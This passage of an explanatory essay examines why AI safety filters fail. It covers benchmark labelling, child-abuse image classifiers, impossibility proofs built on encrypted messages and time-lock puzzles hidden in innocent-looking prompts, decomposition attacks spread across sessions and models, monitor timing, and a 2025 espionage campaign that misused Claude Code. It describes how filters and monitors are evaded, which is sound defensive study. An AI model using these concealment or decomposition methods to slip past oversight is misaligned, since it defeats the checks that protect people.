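The prompts explain part of this spread, but ForbiddenQuestions' scoring method also gave close to the maximum score to answers to the other benchmarks' prompts. It counts almost any real answer as unsafe, whereas StrongREJECT scores answers on whether they contain specific, convincing detail that somebody could act on. A company could therefore report the same model as very safe or very unsafe, depending on which scoring method it picked.

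The correct label for a text can change with the policy. *CourtGuard* (2026), which presents a system that applies whatever policy an operator supplies, re-examined samples from several benchmarks and reversed some labels to fit its own rules. It adds that the original labels were not necessarily wrong, because each benchmark has its own definition of harm. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) found similar inconsistency, though less for answers than for requests. Some benchmarks label borderline requests as acceptable on the assumption that the model will answer them safely, and others do not. This modestly favours filtering outputs, since people and benchmarks seem to label finished answers more consistently.

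### What usable instructions have in common

Most possible texts on a dangerous subject are no use to anyone who wants to cause harm, which narrows the problem. For that person to be able to follow it, a text must name the materials, give the amounts, put the steps in a workable order and perhaps explain what to do when one of them fails. For example, a reader couldn't clean the kettle using a version of the kettle instructions that left out the descaler and the waiting time.

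A user can freely change the language and sentence structure of harmful instructions, but removing the details that make the instructions work also removes most of the danger. A classifier doesn't need a list of all 95 trillion versions, because they all describe an acidic liquid, a wait and a rinse. A classifier that has learned to recognize those ideas can flag a wording that nobody has written before.

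The evidence on labelling gives this argument some support. The near-perfect agreement in *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* was on clearly harmful requests scored with a shared guide, and the labellers for *DisaBench* agreed more about physical harm than about pity. People seem able to recognize concrete help with a dangerous task. If they label it consistently, a classifier has a definite category to learn.

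Harmless instructions have much the same form as harmful ones. A bread recipe, for example, also contains amounts, temperatures and ordered steps. The classifier therefore has to consider both the form of an answer and its subject, and for a dual-use subject even the two together don't separate good purposes from bad ones. The amount of detail that makes an answer usable also varies with the reader. An expert may need only one missing fact, which looks nothing like a set of instructions. A user can also collect instructions piece by piece over several answers, none of which looks like a set of instructions by itself.

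This suggests that filters should do best on narrow subjects that few people have a legitimate reason to ask about in detail, and worst on broad ones, such as computer security, where many ordinary users want the same details as an attacker.

### Known and new images of child abuse

Companies that look for child sexual abuse images have to filter for both known images and new ones. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation* describes how the company uses fingerprints to detect known images and a classifier from Thorn, a child-protection nonprofit, to look for new ones among the files people upload.

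A fingerprint, or hash, is a short code that a program computes from an image and compares with the codes of images people have already found and verified. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind*, a guide for developers, lists several tools for this, including Meta's PDQ. PDQ gives similar codes to an image and a slightly altered copy, such as a resized one. It therefore tolerates more change than a filter that looks for exact runs of tokens, but it still can't detect an image that nobody has added to the list.

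Detecting new abuse images requires a classifier, and classifiers make mistakes. In November, OpenAI (2026) released one with a model card, a document describing a model's training, performance and limits. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) report in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that the classifier's main signal correctly flagged about 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with between 84.5% and 90.3% for the other racial groups in the card.

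If the test images are representative, abuse of Black children is more likely to go undetected. The cause is unclear. Other developers don't publish comparable figures, so nobody outside those companies can tell whether their classifiers do better.

A classifier's errors also depend on the images used to train it. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* explains that a classifier trained on real abuse images can detect cases in which the child's face isn't visible or the nudity isn't explicit. Systems that rely on indirect signals, such as estimated age, can miss these cases.

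OpenAI also tested the classifier on user-uploaded images. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports the company's estimate that the classifier would flag 48% fewer images than the existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones. Each flag would therefore be about twice as likely to be correct. At fal, a company that tested the classifier early, reviewers confirmed 72% of its high-confidence flags as new abuse images, and the other 28% were something else.

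In some ways this is easier than judging instructions. Possessing such images is a crime in most countries, so the law already settles much of what people writing a text policy have to decide for themselves. An image also doesn't become acceptable because the person asking for it has a good reason or has seen similar ones before. The error rates for images therefore can't be used to estimate those for text, but they show that a classifier can miss a lot even when people largely agree on what it should find.

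The two methods for images also support each other. Once reviewers have confirmed a new image, its fingerprint can go on the list, which makes later copies easy to catch. This works because people keep sharing the same files. But a language model writes a new answer for each request, so adding one harmful answer to a list would do little to stop later ones.

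## What mathematical proofs say about filtering

The error rates reported so far are for particular filters, and better training could lower them. Some computer scientists have proved that, under certain assumptions, no filter, however good, can get every case right. The title of Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) reflects a common reading of their work. How much the proofs imply about real filters depends on those assumptions.

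### Rice's theorem and the programs a model writes

A provider might want to block any model-written program that would delete a user's files, but reading the code does not always reveal what the program will do. Glukhov and colleagues connect this problem to Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. According to the theorem, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has a given behavioural property, if some programs have that property and others lack it.

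The theorem covers only what a program does. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) points out that properties of a program's description, such as its length, remain decidable. A filter can therefore always check whether the code contains a particular command, but it cannot always determine whether the program will ever run that command.

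The proof builds on the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a program will ever stop running on a given input. Suppose a program H could always determine this correctly. A programmer could then write another program, D, that takes the text of any program and uses H to check whether that program stops when it receives its own text as input. D then runs forever if H outputs yes, and stops if H outputs no. When D runs on its own text, H's output is wrong either way, so H cannot exist.

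A perfect detector of file-deleting programs could be used to solve the halting problem, which is impossible. To find out whether some program A stops, a programmer could write a new program that runs A without access to any files and then deletes the user's files. The new program deletes files only if A stops, so correctly classifying it would reveal whether A stops.

Rice's theorem assumes a computer with unlimited memory, and Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that it does not strictly apply to real computers. A real computer has a finite number of possible states, so without new input, a program must eventually either stop or return to an earlier state and repeat itself forever. A detector could in principle watch until one of these happens, but this is impractical because even a kilobyte of memory has 2^8192 possible states, a number with 2,467 digits.

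A filter can be useful despite Rice's theorem because it does not have to classify every program correctly. Many programs are easy to classify, such as one that prints a shopping list. For others, the filter can run the code for a few seconds in an isolated environment, or block any program it cannot classify. Blocking these programs avoids possible false negatives but causes false positives, and Rice's theorem does not determine how many such programs there will be.

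In *Position*, the published version of their paper, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) concede that attackers may not be able to find or exploit the undecidable cases reliably. They also give malware detection as an example of how hard it is to judge programs written to avoid detection. Virus scanners face the same theoretical limit, but people still find them worth running.

Rice's theorem is about computer programs, so it also doesn't directly apply to most of the instructions that worry providers, which are written for people to follow. Whether a recipe would make someone ill, for example, depends on chemistry and the reader.

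### When any text could be a coded message

Glukhov and colleagues prove another theorem for texts of limited length, so it does not assume a computer with unlimited memory. It starts from the observation that an encrypted dangerous text is still dangerous if the reader can decrypt it.

The proof uses reversible transformations. A reversible transformation g turns each text into a text, and never turns two different texts into the same one. Anyone who knows the reverse rule, written g⁻¹, can recover the original. The theorem then needs two conditions:

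- The model can apply any transformation g that the user describes to its answer before showing it.
- If a text x is forbidden, then g(x) is also forbidden for a user who knows g⁻¹.

If a user may know any possible method of decoding text, and the filter has no information about which one, then the set of permitted texts must contain either every text or none.

For example, suppose a model can produce only four texts, "sunny", "cloudy", "rainy" and "7291", and 7291 opens somebody's safe. The filter permits the weather reports and forbids the code. Now let g swap "sunny" with "7291". A model that applies g to the forbidden code will output "sunny", and a user who knows the swap can turn it back into 7291, so the filter must forbid "sunny" too. The same argument applies to "cloudy" and "rainy" with different swaps. The filter must therefore either forbid all four texts or permit all four, including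 the code.

The general proof pairs permitted texts with forbidden ones in the same way. The situation is similar to the one-time pad, a cipher whose random key is as long as the message. Depending on the key, the encrypted text could stand for any message of the same length, so someone without the key cannot rule any of them out.

### How much of the coded-message theorem survives in practice

Whoever wrote the rule that replaces "sunny" with "7291" already knew the code. A user who has that rule can read the code from it without asking the model. At most, the model's answer confirms the code. The proof allows every possible decoding rule, including many that a user could have only if they already knew the secret.

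The problem remains despite this objection, because people can agree on a code before they know the message. A codebook could assign a different weather report to each of the 10,000 four-digit numbers without revealing which number opens the safe. One report would then convey the combination. But there are too many possible long instructions to list in a codebook, so a user would need a general cipher, and the output of most ciphers looks like gibberish. Glukhov and colleagues accept that attackers would usually have to choose a transformation without knowing which outputs a filter permits.

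A filter can block text it cannot interpret, but it will then also block compressed data, cryptographic keys and images stored as text, and perhaps languages it handles badly. Glukhov and colleagues discuss a much stricter version, in which the provider approves every possible output in advance. No unexpected text could reach the user, but the model would become little more than a large lookup table.

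Another option is to show the filter the request. The model in the example cannot apply the swap until somebody describes it, and a filter that reads the request can see that description. Glukhov and colleagues concede that their strict result does not apply to filters that use both the request and the answer, as many do. They add that these filters would still face the undecidability problem and be vulnerable to mosaic prompts, which split a harmful task into several harmless-looking requests. The request could also describe the transformation with a complicated program, in which case the filter would have to work out what the program does.

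The theorem assumes that the model can apply arbitrary transformations, and this assumption has become more realistic. In 2023 Glukhov and colleagues noted that language models might not be able to do this, since they often made arithmetic mistakes, but that models with tools for running code could. The 2024 version of their paper includes an example in which GPT-4-turbo gave unsafe answers in encrypted form and other models did not recognise them as harmful. Models have improved a great deal since then.

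The hardest condition to accept seems to be that a text is forbidden whenever it could conceivably be a coded message. A filter can estimate how likely that is. If someone asks about the weather in Oslo and the model answers "sunny", the answer could encode the combination to a safe, but it almost certainly doesn't. Providers already accept some risk of this kind when they choose a threshold. The theorem shows that a filter cannot determine with certainty what an isolated text means to its reader, but the filter could still be right nearly all the time.

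### A puzzle that takes a fixed time to solve

The next results depend on how much computing a filter can do. Filters are usually much smaller than the models they guard, because a large filter would be slow and expensive. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, give the example of Llama Guard 4, an open filter from Meta with about 12 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest commercial models have. Ball and colleagues prove that someone can exploit such a gap by hiding a request in a puzzle that the model has time to solve but the filter does not.

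They use time-lock puzzles, which Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner introduced in 1996. Anyone can solve such a puzzle, but only after a set amount of computing. The person who makes it chooses two prime numbers, p and q, and multiplies them to get n. They also choose a starting number r and a number of steps t. They publish n, r and t but keep p and q secret. The solution is:

r^(2^t) mod n

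Here "mod n" means the remainder after dividing by n. Someone who doesn't know p and q has to start with r and square it t times, taking the remainder each time. With n = 77, r = 2 and t = 10, the squarings give:

2 → 4 → 16 → 25 → 9 → 4 → 16 → 25 → 9 → 4 → 16

The solution is 16. The puzzle's maker can find it faster by using the factorization 77 = 7 × 11. Euler's theorem lets the maker replace the exponent with its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1), provided that r and n have no common factor. Here, (7 − 1)(11 − 1) = 60. The exponent, 2^10 = 1024, leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 60, and 2^4 = 16.

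The shortcut saves little work here, and anyone would soon notice that the numbers repeat. But if n has more than 600 digits and t is a billion, the solver needs a billion squarings, while the maker needs only a few thousand multiplications. Extra processors barely help the solver, because each squaring depends on the result of the one before.

Decades of experience in cryptography support the assumption that no faster method exists, but nobody has proved it. A powerful enough quantum computer could break this puzzle by factoring n. Cryptographers have built time-lock puzzles on other problems that may resist quantum computers, but Ball and colleagues leave open whether their proof can use those puzzles.

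### Hiding a request inside an ordinary prompt

The puzzle is useful to an attacker only if the filter doesn't notice it, and a long string of digits looks suspicious. The proof therefore hides the puzzle inside a prompt that looks normal. It begins with a model M and a program G that writes innocent prompts, such as the ones ordinary users might send. Ball and colleagues show how to build an adversarial prompt writer, G′, and a modified model, M′. To hide a harmful request, G′ does the following:

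1. It makes a time-lock puzzle and finds the solution with the shortcut.
2. It encrypts the harmful request, using the solution as the key.
3. It converts the puzzle and the encrypted request into a string of bits that looks random.
4. It writes an innocent prompt in the style of G, using those bits wherever G would have made a random choice.

The last step works because a computer uses random bits to pick each token according to the model's probabilities. If the bits come from an encrypted message that looks random, the resulting text looks like any other text from G.

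M′ knows the probabilities that G uses, so it can work backwards from the prompt to the bits. Suppose the next token is "yes" with probability 1/4 and "no" with probability 3/4. Two random bits can decide the token, with 00 producing "yes" and the other three combinations producing "no". M′ cannot tell from "no" alone which of the three combinations produced it. The method carries this leftover randomness forward and uses it to choose the next token, so M′ can eventually recover every bit.

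M′ then solves the puzzle by repeated squaring, decrypts the harmful request and answers it. If it finds no hidden request, it answers the visible prompt as M would. A filter much faster than M′ has to stop before it could solve the puzzle, so the prompt looks innocent to it. If the filter blocks such prompts, it will block innocent ones at nearly the same rate.

Ball and colleagues extend the result to some filters that rewrite prompts instead of rejecting them. Their extension hides the request in a watermark, a statistical pattern in the choice of words, and holds only if the pattern survives the filter's edits.

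The theorem covers only filters that take fewer than about t^ε steps, where t is the number of steps the model takes and ε is a number between 0 and 1 that the proof doesn't specify. If ε were 1/2 and the model took a trillion steps, the theorem would cover only filters that take fewer than about a million. So the theorem may not apply to a filter that takes a hundredth as many steps as the model, even though that filter is much weaker.

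The prompt also has to be long enough to hold the puzzle. If n has 2,048 bits, the puzzle takes roughly 4,000 bits before G′ adds the encrypted request. If each token offered two bits of free choice, the prompt would need at least 2,000 tokens. In the formal version of the theorem, the hidden request is very short, since its length grows only with the logarithm of the key length. M′ checks it against a list of harmful requests.

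The attack would not work on a model that does not look for hidden puzzles. In *Lecture 18*, their MIT course notes, Marinov and Fitzgerald (2026) stress that the theorem does not show that any given commercial model is vulnerable to it, because M′ is a newly built wrapper around M. This caveat is somewhat more credible because Greg Gluch, one of the theorem's authors, gave the lecture.

The notes describe the prompt writer and the model as collaborating, while Ball and colleagues write that their result needs no collusion. Both descriptions are fair, because the attacker and M′ share no secret key and any user could trigger the hidden behaviour, but somebody must have built that behaviour into the model. Ball and colleagues also prove versions in which the model shares a secret key with the attacker or publishes its own key. Those versions defeat even filters with far more computing power,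 as long as the filters cannot break the encryption.

### Harm that an output filter cannot see

An output filter could still recognise dangerous instructions that M′ wrote in plain English, even if a time-lock puzzle hid the request in the prompt. Ball and colleagues therefore prove a separate theorem for output filters.

In this theorem, the function H′ measures how harmful each text is by what eventually happens when somebody uses it. Neither the model nor the filter has access to H′, and computing it may take far longer than either could run. For any model M, any harmless prompt x and any harmful request m, the proof constructs a model M′ whose answers to m are harmful under H′. No efficient filter can distinguish those answers from the ones that M gives to x. This holds even if the filter reads both the request and the answer and runs for longer than the model, so the theorem also covers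 the filters that the result of Glukhov and colleagues does not.

The construction reuses the method for hiding requests. M′ writes an ordinary-looking answer and uses a time-lock puzzle in place of its random choices. The puzzle takes too long for any realistic filter to solve. H′ solves the puzzle and counts the text as harmful if it finds a harmful message inside.

The theorem assumes both a specially built model and a kind of harm that no efficient test can detect. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in an earlier version of the paper, *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, that output filters are trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise. They had in mind harm that is harder to recognise, such as a complicated business plan that would quietly exclude customers with certain characteristics.

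That is a real problem, but it is different from stopping usable instructions. People have to be able to read instructions to follow them, so a text that no efficient program can decode is of no use to them. A milder version is more plausible, in which the model hides a puzzle in its answer. A filter may have only a second to decide, while a patient user could spend a week solving the puzzle, without having agreed on a key with the model. But the model would hide a puzzle only if somebody had built it to do so or if it was following a request, and a filter can look for a request made in plain language.

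### From a claim about judgment to a claim about resources

In the 2025 preprint, Ball and colleagues argued that an AI system's intelligence cannot be separated from its judgment, meaning that filters outside a model cannot make it safe. The version published in 2026 at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, has a new title, leaves that conclusion out of its abstract, and moves the discussion of judgment to an appendix. The new abstract also specifies that the result on input filters depends on a gap in computing power between filter and model. The conference's website still lists the paper under its old title, *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, with the old abstract.

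The published version still concludes that safety cannot come from filters outside the model. It adds that filtering requires access to the model's internal workings and about as much computing as the model itself, so spending on safety must match or exceed spending on capability.

The theorems show that certain weaker filters fail, but they don't establish that a filter as powerful as the model would succeed. Marinov and Fitzgerald note that such a filter might also be fooled by inputs designed for it. The output theorem applies even to filters that use more computation than the model, so matching the model's resources would not be enough in that setting.

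The appendix applies the argument to a proposal by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues to check more dangerous systems with a cautious AI system that explains the world without pursuing goals. Ball and colleagues ask why anyone would keep using the untrusted system if the trustworthy one were just as capable. According to the lecture notes, a filter as powerful as the model would also need aligning. These are reasonable objections to relying on a single, equally capable filter. But checking an answer is often easier than writing one, so a filter may not need all of the model's abilities. Two imperfect systems can also be safer than one if they tend to fail on different requests.

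*Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) argues that external filters miss useful evidence because they have no access to the model's internal states. Someone who could inspect M′ might find the part that detects puzzles. But moving judgment inside the model brings its own problems. Glukhov and colleagues doubt that methods based on internal states could offer guarantees either, since a detector trained on those states can make mistakes like any other classifier. The refusals that developers train into models are also a form of internal judgment, and they fail too.

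### Worst cases and everyday error rates

A worst-case theorem shows that at least one failure exists, but not how often failures occur. The same theorem can hold for a filter that misses half of all harmful answers and for one that misses one in a million. To estimate how often users will see harmful text, a provider has to measure the filter's performance on real traffic.

Cryptographers have good reasons to care about the worst case. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) recalls that people once considered a cipher secure until somebody broke it. Today a system counts as secure only if every efficient attacker has a negligible chance of success. Everyday error rates offer little reassurance by that standard, because an attacker will look for the rare cases in which the filter fails.

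Attackers also sometimes exploit weaknesses that had seemed contrived. The 2025 preprint gives the example of a 2016 attack on programs running on the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, in which the attacker used a flaw that had once seemed purely theoretical to steal more than $60 million.

The time-lock theorem has inspired a practical attack. Quanta Magazine describes how Jaiden Fairoze and colleagues disguised requests with a simple puzzle that several commercial models could solve but their filters could not. They used no real cryptography. The attack supports the idea that a filter less capable than its model leaves an opening, but a provider could close this one with a filter that can solve the puzzle. Ball and colleagues instead describe the attack as getting past safeguards inside the models. If they are right, the attack weakens the case for relying on the models' own judgment.

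Their experiments offer limited support for the theorem. They sent 1,097 known jailbreak prompts through two open filters, and a substantial share got past both the input check and the output check. Simple disguises let more prompts past the input check in nearly every case. But one of the filters had 8 billion parameters, and two of the three models it guarded had 3 billion and 7 billion, so its failures with those two cannot be due to the filter being smaller than the model. The measure for output filters also counted every answer that got through, whether or not it was harmful.

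Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, tested whether extra computation could eliminate harmful output. They applied several kinds of filter to a range of models and let the filters make more and more queries before choosing an answer. The rate of harmful output fell at first, then levelled off above zero for every model and filter they tried.

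They interpret this as a sign of a lasting minimum level of harm, but they identified harmful answers mainly by looking for keywords, which can flag a harmless answer or miss a harmful one. Some of the apparent minimum may be measurement error. Even an accurate measurement would apply only to the filters they tested, most of which relied on simple rules and scores. A better classifier might reduce harm much further.

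The worst-case results matter most to someone who must filter a model they do not trust and cannot inspect. Ball and colleagues have this situation in mind when they recommend that government auditors get access to models' internal workings. A regulator who can only send prompts and read answers cannot rule out a hidden mode like the one in M′. A company that filters its own model is in a better position because it controls the training and can examine the result. The model could still have a hidden mode that the company failed to notice, but for ordinary requests the more pressing question is how often the filter makes mistakes.

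## Harm spread over many harmless answers

A filter can classify each answer correctly and still fail to prevent harm. Suppose a company's chatbot may give out the total pay of each team, but not anybody's salary. It tells a user that the design team was paid $31,000 in May and, in a separate conversation, that the team was paid $26,500 in June. A filter should pass both answers, because neither contains a salary. But if the user knows that Maria left the team at the end of May and that nothing else changed, they can subtract the figures and learn that she earned $4,500 a month.

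Researchers call this splitting "decomposition". An attacker who uses it never needs a forbidden answer from the model, so a more accurate filter on single answers does little to stop them.

### The mosaic argument

Glukhov and colleagues, whose theorem on coded messages covers single answers, made a separate argument about series of answers in the same 2023 paper. They call the requests in such a series mosaic prompts and describe the forbidden result w as:

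w = S({e₁, e₂, …, eₙ})

Each e is a permitted piece, and S is the structure, the knowledge of how the pieces fit together. In the payroll example, the pieces are the two totals, S is the subtraction and the fact that only Maria left, and w is her salary. The user can ask for each piece in a new conversation, so a filter that checks one exchange at a time never has the other pieces. It also lacks S, which may exist only in the user's head.

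The argument applies to every kind of output filter, including verbatim filters. Any forbidden text consists of letters, and a filter that blocked letters would make the model useless. In principle, even two permitted answers are enough, because they can stand for 0 and 1, so the user can collect a text one bit at a time. At eight bits per character, a page of 2,000 characters would take 16,000 requests. An input filter might well also notice the odd instructions.

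Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that a provider could need unreasonable resources to check combinations of answers as well as single ones. Just 1,000 approved answers form about 166 million different sets of three.

The main limit acknowledged in the paper is that mosaic prompts work only for a user who knows or can obtain S and knows which permitted questions to ask. As with the coded weather report, anyone who can put the letters of a secret in the right order already knows the secret. Decomposition therefore helps experts more than novices. An experienced clockmaker who needs the size of one spring can ask for it, while a beginner may not know that the clock has such a spring.

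That is somewhat reassuring for providers, since most people lack expertise in dangerous subjects, but it was probably more reassuring in 2023. Glukhov and colleagues already suspected that a user might get the structure from the model itself, and in later experiments a second model did the planning.

### Measuring what a series of answers reveals

If no single answer is forbidden, counting forbidden answers will not measure the harm. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, measured what the attacker learns instead. They distinguish attackers who try to force a forbidden output from "inferential" ones, who only want to work out a forbidden fact. For a question with one correct answer, let p₀ be the probability that the attacker gives to that answer before questioning the model, and p₁ the probability afterwards. The leakage is:

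p₁ × log(p₁ / p₀)

The logarithm measures the factor by which the attacker's confidence grew, so it is the same for a rise from 0.1 to 0.9 as for a rise from 0.001 to 0.009. An attacker at 0.009 still has almost no idea of the answer, and multiplying by p₁ makes the second rise count for less. With natural logarithms, the first rise scores about 1.98 and the second about 0.02.

In their experiment, a small model acted as the attacker. It broke multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and chemistry into harmless-looking ones, put these to a larger model and used the replies to choose an answer. The team used only questions that the classifier Llama Guard 3 flagged as unsafe, and the same classifier filtered the larger model's inputs and outputs. Leakage was scored on a scale where going from a one-in-four guess to certainty would score 1.39. With Mistral 7B as the attacker, decomposition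 averaged 0.95 per biology question, compared with 0.43 for an automated jailbreak. The filter raised 0.34 flags per decomposition attack and 1.15 per jailbreak, and an attack typically took six exchanges. In chemistry, decomposition's advantage with the same attacker was small enough to be chance. These scores measure information rather than danger, since answering a multiple-choice question correctly is far from being able to hurt anyone.

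The paper then asks what a filter could guarantee. Suppose that it keeps the expected leakage of any single answer below ε, and that it has no memory of earlier conversations. After k answers, the total leakage is at most:

kε + D

D measures how strongly the answers depend on one another once the secret is fixed. If they are independent, D is zero and the total leakage is at most the sum of the leaks from each answer. In the payroll example, each total reveals almost nothing about Maria's pay, so ε is tiny, but the totals depend strongly on each other because both include the same five other salaries. D therefore accounts for nearly all of the leakage, and a strict limit on each answer barely protects her.

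To enforce a limit, the researchers propose withholding answers at random. The system returns the real answer with probability t and a blank otherwise. It sets t to ε/L, where ε is the leakage allowed per answer and L is the most that any one answer could leak, or to 1 if ε is larger than L. Suppose a provider wants 100 independent answers to leak no more than 0.1 in total, so ε is 0.001. If L is 0.5, then t is 0.002, and users get an average of one real answer for every 500 questions.

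Nobody would use that chatbot. The provider would also have to estimate what every possible attacker already believed, which seems hopeless. But Glukhov and colleagues prove that any filter with such a guarantee must make the chatbot less useful to some degree. A harmless user can still learn a lot if they want different facts from the attacker, or if the answers lead the attacker towards permitted conclusions. With dual-use knowledge, though, the harmless user and the attacker want the same facts.

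Privacy researchers faced the same problem earlier. A rare combination of other details could still identify people after their names were removed from a database. One response, differential privacy, adds controlled noise to the answers, which makes them somewhat less accurate.

### Combining models that are each safe

The pieces can come from more than one model. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, paired a capable model that refuses harmful requests with a weaker one that often complies but does poor work. The capable model did the difficult, harmless part of a task, and the weaker one did the easy, harmful part. In some tests the weaker model also came up with the harmless sub-tasks, so the human attacker didn't have to.

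The best-known result in "Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models" concerns programs with deliberate security flaws. Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B together succeeded in 43% of cases, while neither exceeded about 3% alone, the largest gain in the test. Mistral 7B rose from 24% alone to 50% with Claude's help, and Mixtral, a larger open model, gained only six points. GPT-4 graded the results, and all of these models are long obsolete.

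Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) ran a harder version of the test in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, seeking questions that a weak model could not answer and a well-guarded model would refuse. About 1% of their 4,800 candidates met both criteria, including 50 on biology. When asked directly, GPT-5 correctly answered 1.3% of the biology questions, because it refused nearly all of them. The best conventional jailbreak raised this to 18.7%. The score reached between 45% and 51% when a small open model split the questions into sub-questions for GPT-5 and combined the replies, although GPT-5 still refused about half of the sub-questions.

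Part of that score is luck, since the questions were multiple-choice, and the "correct" answers were those on which several strong models agreed. Still, a good check suggests that the gain came from avoiding refusals, because decomposition made the results worse on harmless questions, which the strong model would answer anyway. Decomposition also had no special advantage against weakly guarded models. For example, ordinary jailbreaks extracted more from Gemini 2.5 Pro than decomposition did.

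More recent models vary widely in how vulnerable they are to decomposition. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) tested nine of them on two harmful tasks, one involving online fraud and one involving a weapon, which an expert had split into parts in advance. Success meant obtaining at least half of the components on a checklist. The average success rate was 18.7% when the models received the parts in a single request, 26% in successive messages of one conversation, and 37.4% in separate sessions with no shared memory. But decomposition did not meaningfully help against some models, notably Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4. With only two tasks, the averages are weak evidence about other kinds of harm.

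More capable models may also give attackers more useful answers to harmless questions. In *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) split 600 harmful goals into five neutral questions each and changed only the model that answered them. Within the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, AI judges usually found the combined answers from larger models more useful for the harmful goal. GPT-5.2 partly refused 19% of the neutral questions, more than any other model tested, but its combined answers were still competitive with those of the other models; a partial refusal can still contain the information the attacker needs.

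They also offer a theorem to explain the effect of scale. Let R be the risk that the combined answers are harmful, and R* the same risk if the model reproduced the patterns in its training data perfectly. Then, for k similar questions:

|R − R*| ≤ √(kΔ/2)

Here Δ is the average amount by which the model's predictions of whole answers fall short of perfect. As models improve, Δ shrinks and R must approach R*, whether R* is high or low. However, the bound is very loose, so the experiments are better evidence than the theorem. If a model falls short by only 0.01 per token, Δ is 5 for an answer of 500 tokens. Five questions then give a bound of about 3.5, which is no constraint because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1.

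### Judging whole conversations

The obvious response is to give the filter more to read. Pramod and colleagues tested 17 monitor set-ups. Monitors are programs that score how suspicious an agent's work looks as it goes along. With false alarms limited to 10%, most set-ups caught between 78% and 96% of the split tasks. The 78% came from a simple monitor that read only the agent's current message, so many of these tasks must have included at least one step that looked bad by itself, which a careful attacker would avoid.

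The monitors were much worse at timing. The researchers marked a window in each harmful transcript, from when the agent first committed to anything harmful until it carried out the overall goal. The best monitor raised its first flag inside that window in only about half the cases. Nearly all its other first flags came too early, often during preparatory steps. An early flag may look like a success in a benchmark, but in real use it would interrupt people who had not yet done anything wrong, including some who never would.

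Reading the whole conversation doesn't help if the attacker starts a new one for each part.

### Judging whole accounts

A provider can instead keep a record for each account. Brown and colleagues first showed that single prompts reveal little. They measured how often a detector ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Llama Guard 3 scored 0.71 on jailbreaks but 0.60 on the parts of split tasks. Training it on examples of the same attack raised the split-task score to 0.76.

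The researchers then tried judging users instead of single prompts. Checking only a user's latest messages failed, because an attacker could follow the important ones with many harmless ones. So they kept each user's 30 most suspicious prompts, out of as many as 400, and asked a model to look for a pattern. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, the score rose from 0.71 for single prompts to 0.86 for users. Attackers could still cause more false alarms by mixing in many harmless requests.

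Isak and Dressman keep a checklist instead. Experts list the components that a known type of attack requires. After each session, a model reads the answers and marks each component as present (1) or absent (0). The system combines the sessions with a logical OR, so a component stays marked once it has appeared:

1000 OR 0010 OR 1000 = 1010

This account has obtained two of four components. Obtaining the first component again does not change this total, and a harmless session adds only zeros. The system flags the account once the account has obtained a chosen share of the listed components.

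In a test with 336 scenarios, judging sessions separately caught 44.6% of the attacks, and the checklist caught 75%. Another method, which picked out the 20 most suspicious messages from all sessions, caught 72%. Most of the improvement therefore came from looking across sessions. The checklist outperformed the other method mainly when the attacker flooded the history with copies of one message, which pushed other evidence out of the 20 selected messages.

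The checklist can only find attacks that an expert has already broken down into steps. It may also wrongly flag busy professionals, because marks never expire. A web developer who builds login pages and sends customer emails could, over time, tick the same boxes as a fraudster. It is hard to tell from the balanced test set how often that would happen among millions of ordinary accounts.

Both methods assume that one attacker uses one account. To link accounts, Isak and Dressman suggest using payment details, device fingerprints and IP addresses. Liao and colleagues' system instead retrieves earlier queries that may serve the same hidden goal, and a classifier assesses them together. Finding these queries is difficult because they can look unrelated. In the paper's example, somebody working on a robotics project asks separately about battery chemistry, motor torque and sensor calibration.

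In a bank of 50,000 real user queries, the first result belonged to the right goal about 96% of the time. That fell to 77% when the researchers added similarly worded queries with other purposes. Such mistakes could be serious because the system might combine one person's question with a stranger's and infer a plot that neither intended.

### The espionage campaign disclosed in 2025

Criminals and spies already split their work into separate requests. Brown and colleagues cite a threat report on people who applied for remote jobs under false identities and used chatbots for each step, including cover letters and interview answers, which thousands of honest applicants also ask for.

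A more serious case became public in November 2025, when Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) described an operation that misused Claude Code, the company's programming agent. MITRE, a US nonprofit that catalogues attack methods, attributes the operation to a group probably linked to China and counts about 30 targets in technology, finance, chemicals and government. The operators divided the attacks into separate tasks and adopted false personas. According to a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large Scale AI Orchestrated Cyberattack*, they posed as a cybersecurity company doing defensive tests, and Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the operation independently.

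The operators combined decomposition with deception, so this case does not show how far decomposition alone would have got them. Anthropic credits the discovery to its Threat Intelligence team, which investigates misuse. Unlike a filter on single answers, such a team can examine many answers together, but only if someone has kept records of them.

### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

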